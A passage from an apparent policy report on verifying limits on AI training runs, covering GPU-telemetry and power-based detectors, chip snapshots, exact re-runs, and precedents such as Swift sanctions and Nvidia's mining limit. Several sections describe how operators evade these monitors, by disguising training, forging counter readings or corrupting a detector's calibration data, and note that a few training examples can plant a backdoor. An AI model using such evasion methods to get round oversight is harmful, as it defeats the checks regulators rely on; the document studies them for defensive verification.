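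Older classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network bandwidth and chip utilisation, according to Ansari, but nobody was trying to hide the training. Four studies from 2026 also tested disguised training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari) used the counters that Nvidia's GPUs report to software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp) used a current probe clamped around a GPU's power cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson) used a similar probe to look for any departure from declared work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) simulated a single power meter for an entire site.

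| Study | Data | Main result | Against disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected for the hardest ones, when new to the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected |
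| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre power | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected over a day |

### What it costs to hide training

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which an evader invented disguises for training and a defender retrained the classifier to detect them. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier, and one of its tactics was to train only while the copy estimated the probability of training at below 30%. Such tactics evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise in its training data. It also caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, which is more relevant to large runs. No test used more than eight GPUs.

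All of this assumes that the counter readings can be trusted. A customer who rents a GPU may be unable to alter the counters, but an owner who controls the software can report false values or replay a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for tamper-resistant counters and signed readings, both of which Nvidia would have to supply.

An external probe avoids this problem because the owner has to change the work itself to fool it. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. The hardest one to detect mixed ordinary inference with brief updates using LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. An extra test for a dip in power raised detection to at least 98%.

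In Kimpson's method, a verifier records the GPU doing the work its operator has declared and later looks for anything different, so the verifier needs no examples of forbidden work. The method detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 32,500 GPUs would produce about 3,700 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to look for alarms that occur on many GPUs at once.

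The operator can also corrupt the recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all the training that ran alongside inference in one test. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still recognised undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job would have found nothing wrong.

A power meter for the whole site is less precise but much easier to install, and it works with any vendor's chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that an operator could defeat their detector only by varying the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree. In small-scale tests, this variation meant that reaching the same result took 93% to 267% more computing. If the increase were the same at large scale, hiding the 32,500-GPU run would take 63,000 to 119,000 GPUs. But the power data came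 from a simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm could trigger the detector.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying workloads by power use and similar signals would be difficult against a determined state. The newer results are more encouraging, but none comes from a working cluster of thousands of chips. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model generates many answers, which is inference, and then learns from the good ones. A classifier could therefore label every chip correctly and still count only part of a training run.

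Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting what chips can be used for, rather than guessing their use afterwards. Each group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but very slow ones to the outside, enough to send text to users but too slow to share training updates. This would allow inference but make a large training run across many groups inefficient.

### Shavit's stored snapshots

A developer might admit to a training run but lie about its size or data. Shavit's proposal combines evidence from the chips, the developer's records and inspections.

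1. At random times, firmware on each chip saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory. It also stores a hash of the copy where the owner can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, containing the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the whole model).
3. Inspectors use a register of chip owners to choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
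4. The developer supplies the transcript that it says produced each snapshot. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, re-runs the training between them, and checks that the result is close enough to the later one.

The snapshots have to come at random times, or the developer could swap in a different model just before each one.

Inspectors would need to check only a few chips to find a large training run. Suppose a run has already passed the legal limit and continues for 30 days on 32,500 of a country's 100,000 chips. If each chip in the run saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in that time. Inspecting seven of the country's chips at random would then have a more than 90% chance of finding evidence of the run. Finding smaller runs worldwide takes far more work. Shavit estimated that detecting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among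 10 million chips would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

A dishonest developer might present one long run as several short ones. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a short published number, so a second stage that began with a partly trained model would stand out. This rule would also help detect a run split between Nvidia chips and TPUs, but only if an inspected chip had a snapshot from the second stage.

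Shavit presented the scheme as a set of open problems. Firmware has to find the model in a chip's memory, which programs arrange in different ways. It also can't easily distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling, so some chips would need exemptions. The hardest problem is proving that a transcript is genuine, since researchers had already forged the records that earlier schemes relied on.

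### Making a re-run match

A re-run rarely gives exactly the same model, because computers round after each step and the order of the steps affects the result. In 16-bit arithmetic, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 equals 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) equals 0, because the computer rounds −65,503 to −65,504. In an example from *Hawkeye*, the same short multiplication produces 0 on an Nvidia L40S GPU and 0.002 on an Nvidia A100. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different GPUs divide the work differently, so an H100 and an older V100 can train models that are about equally accurate overall but make very different predictions.

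A verifier who accepts small differences between a training run and its re-run could miss cheating that falls within them. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) warns that a few training examples can be enough to plant a back door in a model. Later researchers have therefore tried to make re-runs match exactly.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia GPUs exactly on a CPU. The developer doesn't have to change its code, but the verifier has to know which GPU the developer used.

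*Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that performs operations in the same order on different makers' hardware. Donaghy and colleagues used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay any step of the training on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary CPU and get exactly the same numbers, although fixing the order slows the computation somewhat. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end, which suggests that exact repetition on the same kind of hardware is practical at a much larger scale.

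Other work has made keeping records less burdensome. In *SciCheck* (2026), a developer publishes a hash of its checkpoints before anyone chooses which segments to check. Once the segments are chosen, it can delete the other checkpoints, which saves a lot of storage because each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a signed fingerprint of the model at every update and replay a random sample. This made training a 2-billion-parameter model take up to 19% longer. Shavit had warned that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%. The practical version of Liu and Sharma's system also assumes that a developer can't tamper with a disguised program on its own computer, which is a weak basis for a treaty.

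Mathematical proofs could make re-running unnecessary, but according to *OVIG* (2026), they still require too much computation for routine use with large models. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one update of a trillion-parameter model would take about a day.

Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating but usually miss a small change. If a developer faked 1% of the segments, checking 300 would expose it with 95% probability. If it faked one segment in 10,000, the same number of checks would expose it with only 3% probability. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the work among many independent auditors who together would replay every step.

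*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a statistical test that avoids re-running some of the training. The test relies on the fact that models briefly fit examples unusually well just after training on them. It can help show that a developer used the data it declared, but Liu and Sharma report that such tests are poor at detecting extra, undeclared data.

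### Accounting for the remaining chips

Proving that a declared run happened doesn't rule out undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND study by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), therefore combines re-running declared work with an account of all the computing at a site. The verifier adds up the chip-hours the declared work should have needed and uses power meters or similar sensors to compare that total with what the chips could have done.

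A developer with 100,000 H100s has 876 million GPU-hours a year. The 10²⁶-operation run takes about 70 million, or 8% of them. To rule out a hidden run of that size, a verifier would have to account for more than 92% of the capacity, including idle time, repairs and failed experiments. An operator could also claim that its declared work ran less efficiently than it did and use the spare GPU-hours for something else.

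### What a common software stack adds

If nearly everyone used Nvidia's software, verification would be easier in three ways. The most useful is having uniform counters. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation, released in 2016, provides in the same form. A classifier trained on eight GPU models identified ordinary training on the ninth with at least 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained on a single gaming GPU often failed on data-centre chips, so a classifier needs varied examples as well as uniformly named readings. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test AMD's chips or TPUs.

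A common stack also helps verifiers compare results. An inspector with the same GPU and cuBLAS version can reproduce the results of a segment much more closely than one using a different vendor's chip. But results vary between Nvidia's own GPU generations, so CUDA doesn't provide a single reference result. OPEN-1B also shows that developers can get exact matches without relying on one vendor.

Finally, Nvidia could use its single update channel to distribute both firmware that saves snapshots and libraries that mark where a model sits in memory. Shavit suggests a similar change to standard training libraries. The marks would help a verifier read snapshots from a developer that used Nvidia's libraries, but a developer with its own kernels could avoid them.

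Only some of these advantages come from CUDA. If Nvidia published CUDA's source code, its GPUs would still have the same counters and accept the same signed firmware, and inspectors could examine the libraries more easily. If CUDA stayed closed but a dozen companies made chips for it, programs would look alike, but the counters and rounding could differ from chip to chip.

### What Nvidia's software cannot show

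CUDA can show that a GPU is multiplying matrices, but not what the numbers represent. The same cuBLAS kernel can serve a medical model and one that finds security holes to attack. One of Shavit's examples is a rule about whether training data includes code for cyberattacks. A verifier could not enforce that rule by counting operations and would need the training transcript, a record of the training run that includes its data.

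Unlike Nvidia's software, a power meter on the building or a vendor-neutral library such as RepOps can cover other vendors' chips as well as Nvidia's. Neither requires a regulator to work through Nvidia.

Nvidia's evidence would be least persuasive in an agreement between rival states. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, Chinese officials might fear that Nvidia's secret firmware was spying on them, and that Washington could get Nvidia to sign a version without logging for American data centres. American inspectors would have the same doubts about Huawei's firmware. Shavit raises the possibility that a chip maker and a developer could collude to disable the logs, and recommends open designs for the security hardware so that both sides can inspect them.

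Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that read network traffic, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. If one failed or one side didn't trust it, the others could still expose a violation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. States could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes much sooner, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

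Treaty proposals still rely mainly on human inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven would use on-site inspectors, while only three would re-run declared work. If monitoring left too much doubt, inspectors could switch off the power to a site, but only if they knew about it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become the main difficulty as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

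### Cloud companies as verifiers

For a domestic rule, regulators could start with the rental records that cloud companies already keep for billing, which Ansari rates as ready to use now. Cloud companies can also read a GPU's counters through software the customer doesn't control, which removes much of the risk of forged readings.

A cloud company that rents out both Nvidia chips and TPUs could see both halves of the split run, whereas Nvidia may not know who the customer is. The cloud company could send an alert when a customer reached, say, half the chip-hours needed for a 10²⁶-operation run, without looking at the customer's code or data. Ansari describes a proposal of this kind.

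A developer could still divide a run between two cloud companies, or rent through several subsidiaries. To catch this, regulators would have to combine the companies' records and know who owns each customer. A common reporting standard would make this easier. It might count chip-hours weighted by each chip's speed, whatever software the customer ran.

Cloud records don't help with machines that a company owns and uses itself, as Google and Meta do. For these companies, an outside sensor or inspector would add more than a report from Nvidia, because either one could cover every kind of chip on the site.

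### Privacy and trade secrets

Counters for power, temperature and utilisation don't record a customer's prompts or a model's weights, which Rahman and Tajdari regard as a major advantage. But even simple usage data can be commercially sensitive, because a rival could use it to estimate the size of a new model and when its training would finish. If Nvidia collected such data from all its customers, it would learn how much computing each one did and could use that in sales negotiations.

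More detailed measurements carry a greater risk of exposing confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to work out a network's structure and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text. Someone who stole readings from a regulator's probe might try the same. Slower sampling should reduce this risk, and their classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate from 10 million readings a second to about 39,000. A meter that reads a whole building's power a few times a second would expose much less, but it would also provide less information about any one GPU.

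Training transcripts are the most sensitive records because they contain the data, the methods and the model. Shavit proposes that the developer hand over only hashes at first. The verifier would later re-run segments on a trusted cluster, and only the verdict would leave it. Such a cluster is a set of computers that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection. Storing checkpoints for inspection still gives thieves more copies of the model to steal. Rival states would also have to agree on whose chips to put in the cluster, and Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

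## What happened when dominant suppliers monitored or cut off their users

A platform can keep its users for decades without anyone exploiting their dependence. Once a government or supplier uses that dependence to monitor users or cut them off, they have a new reason to leave, and others who fear the same treatment may start to prepare. Several cases since 1993 show how quickly users have responded, though none closely matches CUDA.

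### The panopticon and chokepoint effects

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how economic networks can give one state power over others. Networks that carry money, data or goods tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are. A state with authority over a hub can learn what passes through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect. The state can also limit or penalise other countries' use of the hub, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect. People who call Nvidia a chokepoint often use the word more broadly, to include monitoring.

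Monitoring users and cutting them off both require a concentrated network. The oil market, for example, has too many sellers for any one of them to serve as a point of control. A state also needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the network's hub, and if several states share jurisdiction, they may have to act together. It must also have laws and agencies that let it use the hub. The United States had jurisdiction over the main internet companies and used it after 2001 to collect enormous amounts of data. But it had few legal tools for making those companies cut other countries off, and successive governments believed that an open internet served American interests.

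The United States has clearer power to cut off users of AI chips than to monitor them, which is nearly the reverse of its position with the SWIFT financial messaging network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has well-established powers to refuse export licences, but no federal agency has a general right to see what American companies compute. A 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Nvidia is clearly under US jurisdiction, but it supplies only about two-thirds of new AI computing power, so it is a less complete hub than SWIFT, the one Farrell and Newman studied most closely.

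### Reading the world's bank messages

That hub is Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, which carries the messages banks send each other when they move money across borders. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a proprietary system from the New York bank now called Citibank. By 2016, Swift served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

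In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked Swift for access to its records, and Swift refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena. Swift kept a copy at a data centre in Virginia, so it could not easily refuse again. The Treasury searched the data in secret until newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006.

Investigators evidently found the records useful. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* reports that the programme helped produce more than 58,000 investigative leads between 2019 and 2021. The U.S. Treasury (2019) says there is "no doubt" that the programme has made America and its allies safer. The figure and the praise both come from governments that use the programme, and a lead is not a foiled attack, so the programme's effect on terrorism is harder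 to judge.

No large group of banks left Swift over the surveillance, but in January 2010 Swift began storing messages sent within Europe only in European and Swiss data centres. This would have ended American access to much of the data, according to the European Parliament, so the United States asked for a new agreement. The Parliament rejected the first version that February by 378 votes to 196, according to Hunton's *European Parliament Rejects the SWIFT Agreement*. A second version took effect in August. It lets the Treasury request data held in Europe but excludes payments made through SEPA, the euro payments area, according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. The United States kept most of its access to the network's data, but had to accept conditions nine years after it first demanded the records.

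Nvidia has no equivalent of Swift's archive. Every message between two banks passes through Swift's computers, but a CUDA program runs on the customer's own machine and doesn't have to send Nvidia anything. Before it can monitor customers, Nvidia has to persuade or require them to report to it, as it now does with Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for GPUs.

### Cutting off Iranian and Russian banks

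In March 2012 the EU, under American pressure, prohibited Swift from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions. Iran made reconnection a priority in the talks over its nuclear programme, and many of the banks rejoined in January 2016 after a deal. The exclusion probably helped bring about that deal, but Iran was also under an oil embargo.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and threatened to penalise Swift if it kept serving Iran. The EU objected, but Swift suspended some Iranian banks that November. Swift says it acted to protect the stability of the financial system, while Farrell and Newman see the suspension as a response to the American threat. European governments then set up INSTEX, a separate channel for trade with Iran. It completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

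Russia was a much bigger target. After the invasion of Ukraine, the EU ordered Swift to disconnect seven Russian banks on March 12, 2022 and more on June 14, according to Swift (2022). The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Not a single russian bank has been able to regain access* (2025) puts the total at 93 institutions by September 2025. By its figures, Russian users sent about 157 million messages in 2021 and 18 million in 2024, a fall of 89%. Ukraine is a party to the war, so its figures call for some caution, but one would expect a steep fall after these disconnections.

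Trade fell much less than Swift messages did. In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei used records of individual transactions to separate the effect of Swift's exclusions from that of other sanctions. They estimate that the first round of exclusions reduced Russia's imports from the EU and the United States by 24.2% and the second by 36.7%. Trade with other countries held up better, partly because companies settled it in Chinese renminbi. The departure of Western banks reduced Russia's imports from the West even more, by 48.8%, although governments generally had not ordered their banks to leave.

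Russia had been preparing for eight years, having built its own messaging system, SPFS, after the sanctions of 2014. According to interest.co.nz, SPFS has limited international reach. *Participants from 24 countries connected to Bank of Russia's Financial Messaging System*, from the state news agency TASS, reports 177 foreign participants at the end of 2024. The economist Mesbah Sharaf argues that building such a system is much easier than earning the trust and participation it needs.

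China has made more progress with CIPS, its system for cross-border payments in renminbi. CIPS started in 2015 with 19 direct and 176 indirect participants. By the end of 2025 it had 193 direct and 1,573 indirect participants, according to China Daily, a state newspaper. The total is about a sixth of Swift's membership. CIPS still relies on Swift to carry the messages for a large proportion of its transactions, according to FXC Intelligence (2026). Russia has found it easier to change currency than to replace the network. Roubles accounted for 60% of its foreign trade payments in February 2026, according to TASS's *Share of ruble payments in foreign trade reaches record 60% in February*.

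A bank gains little from leaving Swift for a new messaging network until the banks it deals with join too. A developer that moves a model to another company's chip doesn't need its competitors to follow, so users could leave CUDA faster than banks can leave Swift. But anyone can run a messaging system on ordinary computers, whereas a developer leaving Nvidia needs another source of advanced chips.

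### Google's services on Huawei phones

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, lost access to American software, then to advanced chips a year later. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to supply it. Google stopped providing new Huawei models with its own services, including the Play app store, Maps and software components that many Android apps rely on. Phones already approved kept these services. Huawei could also keep using the core of Android because its source code is public.

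The loss badly damaged Huawei's phone business in Europe and other foreign markets. It made little difference in China, where Google's services had been unavailable for years, and in the second quarter of 2020 Huawei shipped more phones than any other company. In September 2020, a further American rule stopped TSMC and other manufacturers from making Huawei's chips. Huawei's shipments fell from about 240 million phones in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021, though part of the fall came from its sale of the Honor brand.

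Huawei launched its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and offered it on phones in June 2021. That version still ran Android apps. A version without Android support followed in October 2024, more than five years after the restriction. By then HarmonyOS had overtaken Apple's iOS in China, but it had few users elsewhere. After the chip cut-off, Huawei did not have an advanced phone processor made in China until August 2023, and that one was several years behind TSMC's best.

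These events suggest that a large company can survive losing a dominant supplier's software more easily than losing its chips. But software may give a supplier more power than these events suggest, because Huawei had a huge home market where customers didn't need Google, while Chinese AI developers had no similar way to avoid CUDA. On the other hand, Huawei had to persuade thousands of other companies to write apps for HarmonyOS, while an AI developer controls most of the code it needs to move.

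### The 2025 restriction on chip-design software

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors and check the design before a factory makes it. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together hold more than 70% of the Chinese EDA market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

In late May 2025, BIS sent the three companies letters restricting sales to China. Cadence's letter was dated May 23, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025), and Synopsys received its letter on May 29 (Synopsys, 2025). Cadence needed a licence whenever a party to the transaction was in China, because BIS saw an unacceptable risk of military use (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). The government withdrew the restrictions on July 2, after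 about five to six weeks.

The US ban on chip design exports to China achieved more as a bargaining tool than as a limit on military technology. Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* reports that Washington lifted the ban in exchange for looser Chinese controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. Those controls gave China a chokepoint of its own to bargain with. The exchange fits the definition of weaponized interdependence in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020), which centres on gaining a bargaining advantage from a position in a network.

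Five weeks was too short for Chinese companies to replace the software. Designing an advanced chip usually takes more than a year, and changing tools halfway through risks introducing errors. Ning (2025), in *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs*, quotes a manager in Shanghai whose supplier had announced that sales could resume, but no firm that had switched. In September 2025, Synopsys, an American supplier of the software, partly blamed export restrictions for a poor quarter, saying they had disrupted new design projects in China.

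Like CUDA, EDA software is specialised, comes from few suppliers and takes years to master. But it is a better means of control because suppliers usually rent it out with licence keys that expire, so the software eventually stops working if they stop renewing the keys. A downloaded copy of the CUDA Toolkit has no such key and keeps running on the chips it supports.

### The Clipper chip and Intel's serial number

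In April 1993, the US government proposed building monitoring into telephones with the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen.

Companies did not have to use the Clipper chip, and very few did. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access to it. In a Time/CNN poll that year, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. People who wanted private communications could already use free software such as PGP, which gave no keys to the government. By 1996 the government had effectively given up on Clipper.

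Clipper, which Nvidia cites as a warning against off switches in GPUs, is a poor precedent for controls on a product that people already depend on, because it had no established users and no advantage over free alternatives. In the condition b < s + d, the switching cost s and the advantage d were both zero or less, so even a small burden b was enough to keep buyers away.

In January 1999, when most personal computers used Intel's processors, the company announced that each Pentium III would have a unique serial number that software could read. The number was meant to help online shops verify their customers and companies keep track of their machines. The ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* compares it to a Social Security number that would follow people around the internet. Four hours after privacy groups launched a boycott, Intel agreed to ship the feature switched off, according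 to a news report preserved on the Cypherpunks mailing list.

In 2000 Intel dropped the processor serial number from its next processor. An unnamed Intel source, in a report copied to the Politech mailing list (2000), said the benefits were "not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us". Intel officially denied that pressure from privacy groups was the reason, according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), and Microsoft knew of no software company that had used the number. Bad publicity and lack of use could both explain the decision, since Intel had little reason to defend an unused feature in public.

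Hardly any customers had to leave Intel to get their way. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a supplier "exit" and complaining to it "voice", and locked-in customers have good reason to use voice. Nvidia's customers are mostly companies, so a consumer boycott is unlikely, but its largest buyers can complain directly and threaten to order fewer chips.

Computers later got unique identities again, with little protest. Intel had pointed to an industry group, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, as a source of better technology. The group's work led to the Trusted Platform Module, a security component with its own secret key, which Windows 11 has officially required since 2021. It helps owners protect their data and doesn't give every website a fixed serial number. Nvidia's fused GPU keys similarly help protect data in confidential computing, which may explain why customers accept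 them. Customers might object if a regulator used the same keys to track each chip.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried to restrict one type of computation on its own GPUs. In early 2021, people were buying gaming cards in large numbers to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for repetitive calculations. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, to leave more cards for gamers. It also introduced a separate line of mining processors, which brought in about $550 million in its 2022 financial year.

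An Nvidia spokesman told TechPowerUp that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit. It did not apply to cards Nvidia had already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25, 2021, with a limit on its Ethereum mining speed. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that by mid-March Nvidia had accidentally released a driver without the limit, and that it later restored the limit in a new driver. In May, Nvidia extended the limit to new versions of several faster cards. Later that year, mining software recovered about 70% of those cards' full mining speed. In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, a mining company released software that recovered all of it. Ethereum stopped using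 mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limit the next month.

It is hard to tell whether gamers benefited. Graphics cards remained scarce and expensive throughout 2021, but they might have been scarcer without the limit. Miners could also use older cards, buy from AMD or mine other currencies.

This is the closest precedent for a rule on AI training. Nvidia's task was easier in one respect, because every Ethereum miner had to perform the same published calculation, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its code to look different. The failure is therefore strong evidence against relying on a GPU alone to recognise a forbidden workload.

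The miners' success in getting around Nvidia's limit is much weaker evidence against Petrie's permits, which don't depend on recognising a workload. Miners were anonymous consumers, and Nvidia's limit had no inspectors or dedicated law to enforce it, whereas the buyers of the largest AI clusters are known companies with a lot to lose. Data-centre GPUs also have stronger protection, including attestation. But anyone who found a way around an AI limit might keep it secret, while the miners' success quickly became public.

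### How long users took to find substitutes

| Control | When users had a first substitute or workaround | How complete it became |
|---|---|---|
| Russian banks excluded from Swift, 2022 | Before the exclusion, because Russia began SPFS after 2014 | Still limited abroad after four years |
| Google's services withheld from Huawei, 2019 | After two years on phones | Independent of Android apps after five years, mainly in China |
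| Chip-design software restricted, 2025 | Not before the restriction ended | – |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | At once, with existing encryption software | Complete |
| Nvidia's mining limit, 2021 | Within months | Complete after 14 months |

Miners recovered faster than Huawei or Russia's banks because their cards had always been capable of mining at full speed and they needed only the right software. Huawei had to build a new operating system and attract app developers, and Russia had to convince foreign banks to join a network that might expose them to sanctions.

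If Nvidia withheld a CUDA library from a developer that already had a large stock of Nvidia GPUs, the developer would be in roughly the miners' position, and replacing the library would probably take months. If Nvidia refused to sell the developer any more chips, its position would be closer to Huawei's in 2020. A developer that could buy TPUs or AMD's chips would recover sooner, but one that US export controls also kept from buying those might need years.

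Whether users can replace a supplier depends as much on preparation as on the difficulty of the work. Russia had a substitute in 2022 only because it had taken the 2014 sanctions as a warning. A threat or a brief restriction can therefore do a supplier lasting harm by giving users time to prepare for the next one.

### Why monitoring outlasts denial

The US Treasury has been reading Swift's records for 25 years, and Swift has remained the dominant network. But when Swift cut off banks, Russia and even America's European allies responded by looking for other channels. Monitoring does little harm to a law-abiding user, while a user that is cut off may lose its business.

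A simple calculation shows why denial also affects users whom nobody has cut off. Suppose that losing access would cost a user L, and that the user thinks this has a probability p of happening in any year. Its expected loss is

p × L

per year, which adds to the burden b of staying. Take a developer that could prepare a complete alternative to Nvidia for $500 million and would lose $5 billion if Nvidia cut it off. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is $50 million a year, or about $124 million over three years in today's money at a discount rate of 10%. Preparing isn't worthwhile. At 5%, the expected loss over three years is about $620 million, so the developer should prepare even if the rival's chips are no cheaper. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how one well-publicised cut-off could cost a supplier customers all over the world.

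Monitoring can raise p too, because a supplier that knows what each customer does can cut customers off more precisely. Users therefore have to trust whoever collects the data to use it only for the stated purpose. Swift had some advantages in earning that trust. Its member banks own it, the central banks of eleven large economies and the eurozone oversee it, and the 2010 agreement limits what the Treasury may request. Since 2012, a wider forum has let the central banks of China and Russia discuss that oversight, though it gave Russia no veto in 2022. Nvidia is a single company that answers to its shareholders, and its foreign customers have no comparable say in what data it may collect or who may see that data.

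Intel's serial number shows that even identification can provoke a backlash when users see no benefit and no clear limits. A regulator could make monitoring by Nvidia more acceptable by publishing exactly what data is collected and letting outsiders audit how it is used. But foreign customers would still have to trust the US government to respect those limits in a trade dispute. In 2025, the government took less than six weeks to trade away a restriction it had justified on military grounds.

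## How China, Nvidia and competition authorities respond

Chinese developers have had more reason than most to prepare for losing Nvidia's chips, because the United States has repeatedly restricted sales to them since 2022. If each restriction moves more of them from CUDA to Chinese software, the restrictions weaken the chokepoint they depend on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, concludes that the company should keep selling to China. His critics think that China will replace Nvidia whatever the United States does, and that chips sold in the meantime only help Chinese developers catch up.

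### The case for selling to China

Developers who can buy Nvidia's chips keep writing for CUDA, and the models they publish tend to run best on American hardware. If they can't buy those chips, Huawei gets a huge market with no foreign competitor, and can spend the income on better chips and software for export. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes remarks Huang prepared for two House committees on December 1. He warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology of which Huawei became the largest supplier.

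Two days later, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He therefore disagrees with the critics mainly about older chips, such as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, made the same case for the weaker H20, saying the United States should not hand Huawei the entire Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for much of it with a less capable chip. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

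All three men rely on the switching cost, s in the condition b < s + d, to keep Chinese developers on CUDA. But a switching cost only deters buyers who are free to choose, and Beijing can order a company to stop buying Nvidia's chips even if its engineers prefer CUDA.

### The case against

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Critics of such sales doubt that access to Nvidia's chips would change China's plan to make its own, because China set targets for doing so in 2015, years before the American controls. They also think Chinese developers lack computing power more than they lack good software. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was.

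Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia profits from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Their disagreement depends largely on whether Huawei is short of customers or chips. Suppose Chinese buyers want 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) a year and Huawei can make 600,000. If Nvidia sells them 500,000, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China gets 1.1 million instead of 600,000. If Huawei could make 1.5 million, Nvidia's 500,000 would replace a third of Huawei's sales.

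### Huawei's CANN

Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), the software for its Ascend AI chips. CANN includes a version of C++ for writing kernels, a runtime, libraries of tuned operations and HCCL, which connects many chips, as Nvidia's NCCL does. An adapter lets PyTorch code run on CANN. Custom kernels are harder to port from CUDA, because an Ascend chip has separate units for matrix and other arithmetic, and programmers have to manage the movement of data between them.

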